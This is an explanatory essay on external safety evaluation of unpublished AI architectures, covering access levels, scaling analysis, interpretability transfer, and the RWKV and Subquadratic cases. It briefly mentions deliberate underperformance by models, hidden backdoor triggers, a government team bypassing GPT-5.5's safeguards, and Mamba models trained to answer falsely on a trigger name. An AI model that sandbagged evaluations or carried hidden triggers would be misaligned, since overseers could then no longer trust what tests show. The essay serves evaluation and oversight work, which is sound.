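# External safety evaluation of a small developer's unpublished AI architecture

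## What an outside evaluator is asked to judge, and why an unpublished design makes it harder

In an external safety evaluation, people who did not build an AI system test it or check its developer's claims about it. Most of the literature concerns a few large companies whose language models are transformers. This family of designs is well documented, and evaluators have had years to learn how it fails. A small developer's design is harder to evaluate when no outsider has seen it.

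Suppose a three-person company has built a new kind of language model but hasn't published a paper or any code. It says the model is safer than a transformer and asks an independent research group whether this is true. Real startups make similar claims. Guide Labs, which announced $9.3 million in seed funding, describes its product as a new class of AI systems that people can reliably understand and debug, and says current systems, typically transformers, are difficult to audit.

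The company's claim is about its model's architecture, meaning the components and how they connect. A runnable model also needs weights, the numbers it learns in training, so any test the group runs is a test of one architecture with one set of weights. If the model refuses dangerous requests, the cause may be the architecture or training examples that any transformer developer could copy. To attribute the refusals to the architecture, the group needs a comparison. It could test a transformer of similar size that had the same training, or perform an ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of the system to see how much it contributes.

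### Four claims and the evidence for each

"Safer than a transformer" can cover four different claims: that the model performs well, that it will keep improving as it gets larger, that it has a proven property, and that it will not cause harm. Evidence for one gives little support to the others.

Performance is the easiest to check. The evaluator runs the model on a held-out test set (questions the developer has never seen and so cannot have trained on) and compares the score with those of other models. The questions must stay secret, which takes some care if the model runs on the developer's own servers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The developer also has to supply something to test. Prothean Systems announced that its "five-pillar" architecture had solved all 400 tasks of a well-known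 puzzle benchmark in under a second, and it called on researchers to verify the work. The blog aphyr pointed out that the company had not published the repository it told them to use. Even a confirmed score is little evidence of safety, and a high one may be a reason for more caution, since a more able model can do more damage.

The claim about size calls for scaling analysis: training a series of models of growing size to estimate how a larger one would perform. Pathway, a company with a non-transformer design, offers an example of the claim. Its BDH-CQ model has 150 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and solved almost 30% of the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, Pathway's researchers said the results imply that the model's abilities could grow significantly at larger sizes.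 To test such a statement, an evaluator fits a curve to the errors of the whole series, commonly of the form

L(N) = E + A / N^α

Here L is the model's average prediction error, N is the number of parameters, and E, A and α are constants found by fitting the curve. E is the error that remains however large the model gets, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks as N grows. If α is 0.3, a model ten times as large has about half the error above E. The evaluator then fits the same curve to transformers trained on the same data and checks whether the new design's advantage grows or shrinks as the models get larger. The forecast is least reliable for models much larger than those tested. One of Meta's Llama 3 models has 70 billion parameters, more than 450 times as many as a 150-million-parameter model, and over that range a small mistake in α produces a large mistake in the forecast. The curve also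 predicts only L, not what a larger model might do to people.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated property, called the specification, for every input in a stated range. A test establishes the property only for the inputs tried. The worth of the proof depends on the specification. No one seems to have a specification for "causes no harm", so a developer with a guarantee has usually guaranteed something narrower. TypeSafe, a startup, advertises that its Jev model cannot hallucinate, meaning that it cannot make up false statements. Protos' *Meet Jev, the AI that claims it can’t hallucinate* traced this to Jev's design, which writes no sentences and instead picks from at most 255 preset options. The guarantee holds in that narrow sense, but Jev can still pick the wrong option. Because the guarantee comes from the architecture, it would survive any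 retraining, whereas a proof about particular learned weights lapses as soon as the developer trains the model again.

No single method settles whether a model will cause harm. The usual one is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system do harm or break its rules in order to find its failures before others do. Evaluators combine it with elicitation, which uses prompts, tools or further training to get a model to show its full ability, because a model that fails at a dangerous task may only have lacked the right prompt. One successful attack shows that a flaw exists, but many failed attacks may show only that the team ran out of ideas or time. A red team also needs rules to test against. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable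 effects. If the three founders have never written such a policy, the evaluator has to write one or guess at it.

### Who counts as independent

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-party evaluation by the developer, second-party evaluation by contractors, and third-party evaluation by outsiders with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. It credits third-party evaluation with scale (thousands of people are willing to test a public model), diversity of background, and independence. An unpublished system loses scale and diversity almost entirely, because only invited people can test it. Independence is also in some doubt, because even a university research group is closer to a contractor than to a third party if it takes the company's money or needs its permission to publish. Later sections cover the relevant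 contract terms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that large companies' safety frameworks also sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

Evaluators can depend on a developer for more than payment. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, require that evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computing power, data and model access. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests and keep assessing over time. Across twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed an evaluation but did not control the resources behind it had partial independence at most. The study did not cover unpublished architectures, but the finding seems to apply to them too. If a new kind of model runs only on the company's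 own software and machines, the research group can write every test and still depend on the company to run them.

### How far the evaluator can see

How much an outside evaluator can find out depends heavily on the access the company gives it. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, it can also inspect or run the code, and inspect the weights and internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer). Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these types of access with the information and time a developer provides to define three Access Levels.

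| Access Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | What this lets the evaluator find |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model, including versions without safety training; read its written reasoning; switch safety filters off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safety measures, brief statements about internal tests | Obvious vulnerabilities and some dangerous abilities |
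| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train the model further on the evaluator's own data; see the probability it gives each possible next word | Also the methods behind internal tests, and the settings for tools and text generation | Hidden behaviours that further training brings out; more precise estimates of ability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also read and change activations; trace how each part affects the output; train with a custom objective | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Abilities, or deliberate underperformance, that inputs and outputs alone do not reveal |

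The first two levels assume at least 20 working days, and the third assumes more. Outside evaluators have often had less time. Charnock and colleagues note that two of them had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also argue that one kind of access does not replace another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, is very hard to detect from outside even with the full training data.

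Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue for going beyond black-box testing, which they think mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. A model may behave differently in each deployment setting, and outside testers cannot try them all, but inspecting the internals may reveal a harmful ability regardless of the setting. They say red-teaming and tests on unfamiliar kinds of data need only black-box access, while searching for backdoors requires access to at least some of the internals.

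The argument against granting access is that it can reveal trade secrets. An evaluator who sees only next-word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. The three-person company might therefore lose the only valuable thing it owns without ever sharing its code, while a large company would lose one secret among many. Tlaie and Farrell describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the system but cannot copy its weights. This seems the natural kind of access for the research group to request, but it has little precedent. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box methods on a closed model.

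Limited access also restricts what an evaluator can conclude. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), in the publication Transformer. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word for the fix. The research group could easily end up in the same position, with a sound report on a model that the developer has since changed.

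### What secrecy changes

A design can be secret from the public, or secret from the evaluator as well, and the two cause different trouble.

Keeping the design secret from the public prevents replication, because nobody else can train the same kind of model, repeat the research group's tests and notice a mistake. This is a loss, but arguably one that society accepts elsewhere. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation anyway, and that independent auditors can examine them in private and publish conclusions, as financial auditors do. The company may also have a safety reason to keep the design secret. If the design makes powerful systems much cheaper to build, it is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm.

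Keeping the design secret from the evaluator does more damage, because many evaluation tools depend on knowing it. Tlaie and Farrell propose inspecting internals such as attention heads, which are parts of a transformer and may not exist in a new architecture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying what happens inside models, lists applying these methods beyond transformers as one of the field's open problems.

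There is some encouraging evidence that techniques developed for transformers also work on other architectures. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied three such techniques to Mamba and RWKV, two language-model designs that carry a compressed memory forward through the text. They tried to steer the models' outputs, read predictions from the middle layers, and recover correct answers from a model trained to give false ones. Most of this worked, and some of it worked better when they used the compressed memory, which they could do because both designs were public.

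Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, transferred finished tools from one model to another, including a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal states that goes with declining a request. For each of 110 pairs of models from five families, they used ordinary unlabelled prompts to learn a map between the two models' internal states. They proved that a linear map will transfer a tool whenever the two models correspond linearly on the data in question, and they derived a score that tracks how well the transfer works. An evaluator of an unfamiliar design might use that score to spot when a transferred tool may be unreliable. But the method needs the internal states of both models, so it can't be used with black-box access, and nobody knows beforehand whether a truly new architecture corresponds to a transformer in this way.

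Behavioural tests can mislead too. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) reports that diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing it word by word, resisted existing attacks about as well as ordinary models but were highly vulnerable to an attack built around their design. This seems the strongest reason for the research group to insist on seeing the architecture, under whatever confidentiality the company wants. Otherwise the group can run every standard test, record a good result, and miss a failure specific to the new design. Existing frameworks do not help much here. Charnock and colleagues sort the information a developer might disclose into training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures, with no separate category for the model's architecture.

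### What a small developer changes

Charnock and colleagues discuss the burdens of access only for frontier companies, meaning those with the most capable models. Applying their points to a company of three requires a small inference. They recommend a dedicated liaison for the evaluator, which would occupy one of the three staff for a month. They also recommend temporary accounts, audit trails and secure document transfer, and warn that even frontier companies may lack people with the experience to set these up. If a startup has no security specialist, its design may be at greater risk on its own laptops than with a careful evaluator.

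The company has no safety staff, so it may also have no internal test results or list of safeguards to disclose, and even the lowest Access Level assumes both exist. The research group would then be running the first safety tests on the model. It would probably also advise on repairs, and later judge repairs it had suggested.

A small developer faces little outside pressure. Few users, journalists or rival researchers will probe a model they have never heard of, and most formal schemes don't cover its developer. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to systems at most a year behind the state of the art. MINT Research notes that the Illinois law requiring independent audits from 2028 covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Evaluation is largely voluntary for a company outside these limits, so the company has considerable power over the terms.

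Working with a small developer still has advantages for the evaluator. A model with 150 million parameters runs on modest hardware, so thorough testing is inexpensive if the company allows it. The system's designers are also in the meeting and can answer questions on the spot.

### The nearest real cases

There appears to be no documented case of an independent group testing a small developer's unpublished architecture for safety as well as performance. Some may exist under confidentiality agreements, where a search would not find them. The closest documented case is Subquadratic, a startup with a faster way for a model to choose which words to focus on. Its self-published scores met with scepticism, so it hired Appen, an outside model-testing firm, to measure the model. The Next Web reported Appen's results for speed and coding ability, but none for safety.

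Examples of the other parts have to come from other cases. RWKV, which an independent developer built with help from the research group EleutherAI, provides the scaling analysis, although its design was public. The startup Sapient had also published its design, so outsiders could take the system apart and see which components mattered. Formal verification has had its clearest results with aircraft collision avoidance networks, which are tiny compared with a language model and have exact specifications. A trial by OpenMined and EleutherAI shows how an evaluator can test data it is not allowed to see. Red-teaming before release is best documented at large companies, but the startup Magic has a written policy on when a smaller developer should call in outside help.

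## How EleutherAI and an independent developer tested the scaling of RWKV

Bo Peng, an independent developer, began RWKV as an alternative to the transformer architecture for language models. He published his code as he wrote it, but the design was new and had no paper. Outsiders helped him test whether it kept improving as the models got larger, and their later joint paper lists who did each part of the work.

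A transformer predicts the next word by comparing the current word with every earlier one (this is attention), so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. RWKV is a recurrent neural network, or RNN. It reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, the state. In the 2023 version, the core of the state is a pair of running totals:

n_t = e^(−w) · n_(t−1) + e^(k_t) · v_t

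d_t = e^(−w) · d_(t−1) + e^(k_t)

Here v_t holds the content of word t, k_t sets how much that word counts, and w is a decay rate learned in training. Dividing n by d gives an average of everything read so far, in which older words count for less. Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023) give a formula for the size of the state in *RWKV*. For their largest model, the state holds about a million numbers, however long the text is. They acknowledge that squeezing a long text into so little space may hurt the model on tasks that depend on small details from much earlier in the text.

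### Who built it and who tested it

According to the RWKV project's notes, Apple's "attention free transformer" inspired the design. In early 2023 Peng, who posts on Reddit as bo_peng, announced a version with 14 billion parameters. He called himself an independent researcher and thanked EleutherAI and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for the computing power. When a reader asked whether he had considered writing a paper, he replied that he was too busy but would get one out later that year. Another reader complained that the existing description was scattered and hard to read.

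EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, and *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's account of itself, describes a laboratory that works mainly in public. Peng was a member of that server. Latent Space's *RWKV* describes the community around his project as volunteers on Discord, many without credentials and all short of computing power. The paper appeared in May 2023 with 35 authors, 11 of whom, including Peng, gave EleutherAI as an affiliation.

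| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Original idea and code; training of the models | Bo Peng (five others helped with the design) |
| Computing power | Stability AI; Peng's posts also credit EleutherAI |
| Scaling analysis | Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, with Peng |
| Benchmark comparison with transformers | Biderman and six others |
| Comparison with ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Jan Kocoń of Wrocław University of Science and Technology and six others |
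| Organisation of the paper and its experiments | Eric Alcaide and Quentin Anthony |
| Ethics statement | Biderman and Guangyu Song |

The list has no entry for safety testing. Otherwise, a three-person company and a research group might divide the work the same way. The developer trains the models, because it has the code and knows how to keep training stable, and the outsiders choose the comparisons and do the statistics. The weakness is that the outsiders depend on the developer's training logs. They can reduce this dependence by asking for the finished models and measuring the errors themselves on text they choose.

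### How a scaling analysis works

The evaluator first chooses several models with the same architecture and the same kind of training data, each a few times larger than the last. It then estimates each model's training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations that training took, usually as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Peng and colleagues derive the same rule for RWKV, so the evaluator can plot RWKV models and transformers on the same horizontal axis.

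Next comes the loss L, the model's average prediction error on text outside its training set. The evaluator plots loss against compute and keeps only the best loss at each level of compute, since a model of the wrong size for its data wastes some of its budget. It then fits a curve to the remaining points:

L(C) = a · C^(−b) + c

This is the curve from the previous section with compute in place of size. The floor is now written c instead of E, and the exponent b instead of α. Finally, the evaluator extends the curve, writes down the loss it expects for a larger model, and compares that forecast with the result once the developer has trained one.

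The numbers in this example are invented. One unit of compute is the amount used by the smallest run, and a = 1.5, b = 0.15 and c = 1.7. The first three rows are the ladder, and the last two are forecasts.

| Compute | Loss on the curve | Loss on a straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 3.19 |
| 10 | 2.76 | 2.79 |
| 100 | 2.45 | 2.44 |
| 1,000 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| 10,000 | 2.08 | 1.87 |

Suppose the right exponent beyond the ladder is 0.13 rather than 0.15. The model's loss is then 2.26 instead of 2.23 at 1,000 units, and 2.11 instead of 2.08 at 10,000 units. The part of the loss above the floor c is 5% higher than forecast after one factor of ten and 10% higher after two. To reach a loss of 2.08, the company would need about 200 times the compute of its largest run, rather than the forecast 100 times.

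The last column shows a worse mistake, which is to assume that the curve has no floor (c = 0). Such a curve is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and a straight line fits the three ladder runs very well, with an r² (the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for) of 0.996. Yet at 10,000 units the line is off by 0.21, nearly six times the error from the wrong exponent. Three clean points cannot show whether there is a floor, so a high r² within the ladder is weak evidence about how the curve behaves outside it.

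The remedy is the larger run, but in this example a run of 1,000 units costs nine times as much as the whole ladder, so it is the step a small developer is most likely to skip.

### What the 2023 fit showed

Earlier work had found that LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, did not strictly follow the straight-line trend seen in transformers, so it was an open question whether RWKV would. Peng and colleagues trained 45 RWKV models with various combinations of size and amount of data, and report that RWKV does follow the trend. A straight line through the best points had an r² of 0.994. When they extended the line by another factor of ten in compute, the r² was 0.875, which they call an extremely good fit.

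The scaling section doesn't give the sizes of the 45 models. The paper's six main models range from 169 million to 14 billion parameters. Each was trained on 330 billion tokens, so the largest took about 106 times as much compute to train as the smallest.

This is good evidence that RWKV did not stall at the sizes tested, which was the main worry about recurrent networks. It is weaker evidence about much larger models. The fit was a straight line, so it had no floor, and r² does not measure how far off the forecast was in units of loss. It is also unclear whether the extension was a real forecast, since Peng had announced the 14-billion-parameter model months before the paper came out and the authors do not say when they drew the line. Peng extrapolated much further in the project's notes, predicting that a 100-billion-parameter RWKV will be great and that one with a trillion is "probably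 all you need", which is about 70 times the size of the largest model he had trained.

A design can follow a power law and still improve more slowly than a transformer, so the group also needed a direct comparison. They tested RWKV on twelve language benchmarks against three families of transformers (Pythia, OPT and BLOOM), matched by compute, and found that it performed about as well as transformers of similar size. They left out transformers with a more efficient balance of size and data, or with far more training data, to isolate the effect of architecture. This seems right for the scientific question, though a customer would want to see RWKV compared with the best transformer available.

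Comparisons like this also depend on how well the rival model has been trained. Peng later complained, in notes reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, that the transformer baseline in papers on new architectures is usually badly trained. An evaluator who lets the developer supply the baseline therefore risks using a badly trained one. EleutherAI at least knew one of the rival models well, since Biderman had led the work on Pythia.

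### Why smooth loss does not predict a dangerous ability

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not tell the research group whether a larger model could help someone write malicious software.

One reason is that loss is an average over all text. If one token in 100,000 bears on the dangerous skill and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, the average falls by 0.00002, far less than the errors in the example above. Another reason is that many harmful tasks need a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each of 20 independent steps right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of attempts, and at 95% per step it finishes about 36%. Steady improvement in each step therefore looks like the whole skill appearing suddenly.

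Newer RWKV models show a similar pattern in a harmless skill. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, tested four sizes on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The models with roughly 0.1 and 0.4 billion parameters scored 25.4% and 26.1%. An evaluator who tested only those two might have concluded that the architecture couldn't do better than guessing. But the 1.5-billion and 2.9-billion models scored 43.3% and 55.0%. Over the same four sizes, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 48.1% to 73.4% without any such jump.

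The two larger models also trained on more text, so size was not the only difference. Other models' scores suggest that training matters a great deal, and a curve based on size alone would not have predicted them. The previous RWKV version scored 28.3% with about 3 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5, a transformer trained on 18 trillion tokens, scored 47.8% with only half a billion.

Prompt format also affects the results. In the 2023 paper, the group comparing RWKV with ChatGPT first used prompts written for GPT models. When they reordered the prompt to suit RWKV, its score on one task rose from 44.2% to 74.8%. The likely reason is RWKV's fixed-size state. A transformer can still access a passage when it processes the question that follows, while RWKV has to select what to keep from the passage before it reaches the question. The 2025 models could also fail to remember the first token of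 the input unless the text began with a special marker. A research group that ran standard dangerous-capability prompts on the company's model might therefore conclude that the model lacked a capability when the prompt was just unsuitable. The group should first learn from the designers what kind of prompt the model needs, then test for each danger directly at every model size.

### Reading and steering RWKV and Mamba

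The ethics statement in the 2023 paper says that safety measures for large transformers should also apply to RWKV. A year later Paulo and colleagues, who worked at EleutherAI but were not among the paper's 35 authors, tested part of this assumption on RWKV and on Mamba, another recurrent design.

They first tried to steer the models. Their method uses pairs of prompts that contain a two-choice question. One prompt in each pair picks the answer that shows some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and the other picks the opposite. The researchers record the model's activations at the answer letter, average them within each group, and subtract:

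steering vector = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | opposite)

Here h stands for the activations at one layer. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model runs should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely. Paulo and colleagues tried this for seven behaviours, including refusal, survival instinct and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also computed a vector the same way from the recurrent state, which a transformer does not have.

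The second tool was the tuned lens, which learns one simple transformation per layer to turn the model's intermediate values into a prediction of the next word. It shows how the prediction changes from layer to layer.

The last test concerned dishonesty. The researchers trained versions of Mamba to give false answers when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and true ones when "Alice" did. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5.

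| Tool | Tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering through activations | Mamba (2.8 billion parameters), RWKV-5 (7 billion) | Worked for some behaviours, often more weakly than in transformers |
| Steering through the state | The same two models | Worked; using both methods together helped slightly |
| Tuned lens | Three sizes of Mamba, RWKV-4 (3 billion) | Worked; guesses improved with every layer, as in transformers |
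| Probes for the true answer | Mamba only | AUROC of 0.71 to 0.78, against 0.52 to 0.75 for a similar transformer |
| Tools that trace individual circuits | Neither | Untested |

The steering effects were modest. The largest change in Mamba was 0.15, in the probability of a survival-instinct answer. The largest in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, was 0.2, for hallucination. Steering had little or no effect on refusal and sycophancy in models of that size. RWKV also responded less than Meta's Llama 2 on these two behaviours, but their training differed, so the architecture may not be the reason.

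The results are weaker or missing for some of the uses that matter most to a safety evaluator. The tuned lens worked well, but it is mostly useful for understanding models. Refusal, which matters most for misuse, was among the hardest behaviours to steer. The probe for hidden knowledge is perhaps the most valuable tool for safety, but there is no RWKV result for it. In Mamba, it did no better than guessing on two of the eleven tasks, though the transformer failed on the same two. The probes also needed questions that the researchers knew the model was answering truthfully. When they trained one kind of probe on a mix of all the contexts, its score dropped to 0.54 for both architectures.

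### What has changed since

Both studies are now out of date. The 2023 scaling fit is for version 4 of RWKV. *Eagle and Finch* (2024) introduced versions 5 and 6, and the 2025 paper introduced version 7, which Ecosyste.ms' *rwkv-lm* still lists as current. In earlier versions, old information could only fade, but version 7 can replace a particular stored item. Peng and colleagues prove that this lets it recognise every regular language (roughly, any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of settings can check) with a constant number of layers, and that transformers cannot do this if a common conjecture in complexity theory is true. RWKV went through four versions in about two years, which is a practical problem for an evaluator because a scaling curve for one version is weak evidence about the next. A report on an unpublished design should at least name the exact version it covers.

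Version 7 has no comparable scaling study. Its largest model in the 2025 paper has 2.9 billion parameters, about a fifth of the size Peng reached in 2023. The team had at most 96 graphics processors, provided by two companies that are commercialising RWKV, and lacked the resources to train its main models from scratch. Instead, it converted older RWKV models to the new design and continued training them. The four main models therefore differ in training history as well as size, so a scaling curve through them would be hard to interpret. The team also trained three smaller models from scratch on one fixed dataset, partly to help others compare architectures, and these could be the start of a proper scaling study.

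The 2025 paper offers a good way to measure loss on text a model cannot have seen. The team collected papers, code, news, fiction and encyclopedia entries written after January 2025 and measured how far each model could compress them, which is another way to measure prediction error. RWKV-7 with 1.5 billion parameters compressed the text to 8.16% of its size, between Qwen2.5 at 8.06% and Llama 3.2 at 8.23%. A research group could do this with an unpublished model at almost no cost. If it used fresh text, it would not have to keep its questions secret from the developer.

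The loss of RWKV-7 models trained on the larger of two datasets began to rise after about 10,000 tokens, so a test on shorter texts would have missed the problem. A careless evaluator could also have blamed the architecture, even though models with the same architecture trained on the smaller dataset did not have the problem. The team also found that the model is sensitive to numerical precision and that different versions of its low-level code led to differences in training. A research group that rewrites the company's code to run on its own machines may therefore end up testing a slightly different system.

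All the RWKV-7 models in the paper are base models, which means nobody has trained them to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. They have no safeguards for a red team to attack, and harmful output from them would be weak evidence of how a finished product would behave.

Scaling checks on other new designs are often limited. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) proposes a variant of attention and reports that it scales identically to the standard kind. It compares the two at only two model sizes, about 300 million and 2 billion parameters, and the authors cut some experiments short for lack of time. A straight line fits any two points, so the comparison shows little more than that the variant kept up at 2 billion parameters. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) compares three sizes of image model and finds similar power laws for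 standard attention and for linear attention, a cheaper kind related to RWKV's.

Following a power law may not be much of an achievement. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs, a task far simpler than language, and found power laws even when the data had no power-law structure. As they made the training data more like natural language, the exponent changed steadily. They studied only transformers, but if the same holds for other designs, a developer who announces that its model "follows scaling laws" has told the evaluator very little. The useful evidence is how the model's exponent and floor compare with those of a transformer trained on the same data.

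Work on reading and steering has continued, mostly on Mamba. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) identifies parts of Mamba's internal activity that limit its performance and improves the model by steering them. The method also worked on related designs. According to the paper, it is unclear whether it would work on other architectures, particularly at very large sizes. The goal was better performance, so little seems to have been learned since Paulo and colleagues' work about whether anyone can reliably steer refusal in a recurrent model.

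### When the helpers become co-authors

EleutherAI was close to RWKV from the start. *The View from 30,000 Feet*, the group's retrospective, lists RWKV among the communities that its members started. Stability AI supplied computing power for RWKV and, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, also helped fund EleutherAI. Biderman, who did the scaling analysis and led the benchmark comparison, was the group's executive director. None of this is improper, and the paper discloses the affiliations and contributions. But it was first-party evaluation in the California report's terms, because the people who measured the model were also presenting it publicly.

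Co-authors gain from a good result. They make many small choices, such as which rivals to include, which points to fit and whether to call an r² of 0.875 extremely good, and hope probably influences some of them. But without the offer of authorship the analysis might not have happened, because Peng had no time to write a paper and the volunteers were unpaid. The authors also published results that hurt their case, including the sensitivity to prompts and the weakness on long texts.

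The arrangement was tolerable because RWKV was public. Peng had released the code and the weights, and the main training text was also available, so a sceptic could repeat the benchmarks or fit a different curve. Outsiders can't do this with an unpublished architecture, so the evaluator's independence matters much more. If the research group helped the three-person company plan its scaling ladder, fix its training and write up the results, readers would have to rely solely on people who shared credit for the work.

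The 2024 study was more independent. The team had no part in the 2023 paper, tested transformers alongside the recurrent models, and reported where RWKV responded less. But they worked for a group that had helped supply RWKV's computing power. A rule against both helping and auditing a project, discussed in a later section, would clearly have kept Biderman from auditing RWKV. Whether it should also have excluded her colleagues depends on whether it applies to people or to whole organisations, and either version would be hard to apply to EleutherAI, a loose community of volunteers.

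## How outsiders checked the claims of two startups, Subquadratic and Sapient

Outsiders could download RWKV to check its results, but they could not do this with the model from Subquadratic, a startup in Miami. The company launched in May 2026 with $29 million in seed funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Dangel (2026), in *Introducing SubQ*, called its model SubQ the first fully subquadratic large language model. The company explained what its new attention method achieves but kept the method secret, and it hired an outside firm, Appen, to measure the results.

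In 2025 Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, published a paper and the code for its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). That August the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, tested HRM without being asked. Appen checked whether Subquadratic's numbers were right. ARC Prize checked Sapient's numbers and also worked out which part of the system produced the score.

### Quadratic and linear cost

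Ordinary attention, called dense attention, needs about n²/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens. *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* (Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues), Subquadratic's model card for its second model, gives figures of 8.6 billion comparisons per layer for 128K tokens (131,072) and 549 billion for 1M, so eight times as much text takes 64 times as many comparisons.

Sparse attention compares each token with only k selected ones:

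dense cost ≈ a · n²

sparse cost ≈ b · n · k + cost of selecting

If k stays fixed, the middle term is linear, so it doubles when the text doubles. But selection also takes compute. Selecting by position, for example by always taking the nearest words, takes very little but misses anything relevant elsewhere. The obvious way to select by content is to score every pair, which is quadratic again. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a lightweight scorer to select by content. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that in one DeepSeek model, the scorer uses more compute than the attention it selects for once a text passes about 52,000 tokens, and 16 times as much at 1 million.

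Subquadratic says its method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA), selects which tokens to attend to by their content, with compute that grows linearly with input length. This selection step is the part that would be new, and the company keeps it secret. Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* still described linear selection as unverified after Appen's second round of tests.

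### What Appen had access to

*Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026), Appen's brief on the first round, describes two kinds of access. For the benchmark questions, Appen had only black-box access through the company's programming interface, without weights or training data. For speed, it received the "key algorithm code", reviewed it, and ran it alongside FlashAttention-2, a widely used implementation of dense attention.

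A small company with a secret design showed Appen, an outside firm, the code it most wanted to protect. That is a useful precedent for the three-person company, although Appen used the code only to measure speed.

The accuracy scores came from a model behind an interface, and the speed measurements came from code run on a test machine. The brief describes no check that the model was running that code with the same settings, so in principle a slower and more thorough version could have answered the questions. Nothing suggests that this happened, but an evaluator could test for it by sending longer and longer prompts through the interface and seeing whether the wait grows in proportion to their length.

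Appen had probably finished at least some of its tests before the launch, although The Next Web says the company brought in Appen after a sceptical reception. On 6 May, Exame's *Startup diz ter superado limite do ChatGPT* (2026) gave a coding score of 81.8%, the same score as in Appen's brief of 11 May.

### The speed figures

The operation counts below come from Appen's brief, and the times from Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026). One TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations.

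| Text length (tokens) | Dense, TFLOP | Sparse, TFLOP | Dense, time | Sparse, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128K | 142.1 | 18.1 | 320 ms | 47 ms |
| 256K | 568.4 | 36.1 | 1.27 s | 94 ms |
| 512K | 2,273.8 | 72.3 | 5.23 s | 190 ms |
| 1M | 9,095.2 | 144.9 | 21.4 s | 381 ms |

From the first row to the last, the text and the sparse count both grow 8-fold, while the dense count grows 64-fold. At 1M tokens, the sparse code runs 56 times faster than the dense code. Appen ran the tests on an Nvidia B200 chip and averaged five timed runs after three warm-up runs.

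The times are the better evidence for the linear claim. If the timed code contained a quadratic step, the time would more than double whenever the length of the text doubled, and this would be clearer for longer texts. The times in the table roughly double at each step. If the timed code included the selection step, as Appen's description of SSA suggests, selection is linear up to 1M tokens. The comparison with FlashAttention-2 may overstate SSA's speed advantage, because FlashAttention-2 dates from 2023 and newer code written for the B200 might be faster. The company says it tried FlashAttention-3 on that chip and found it no faster than FlashAttention-2.

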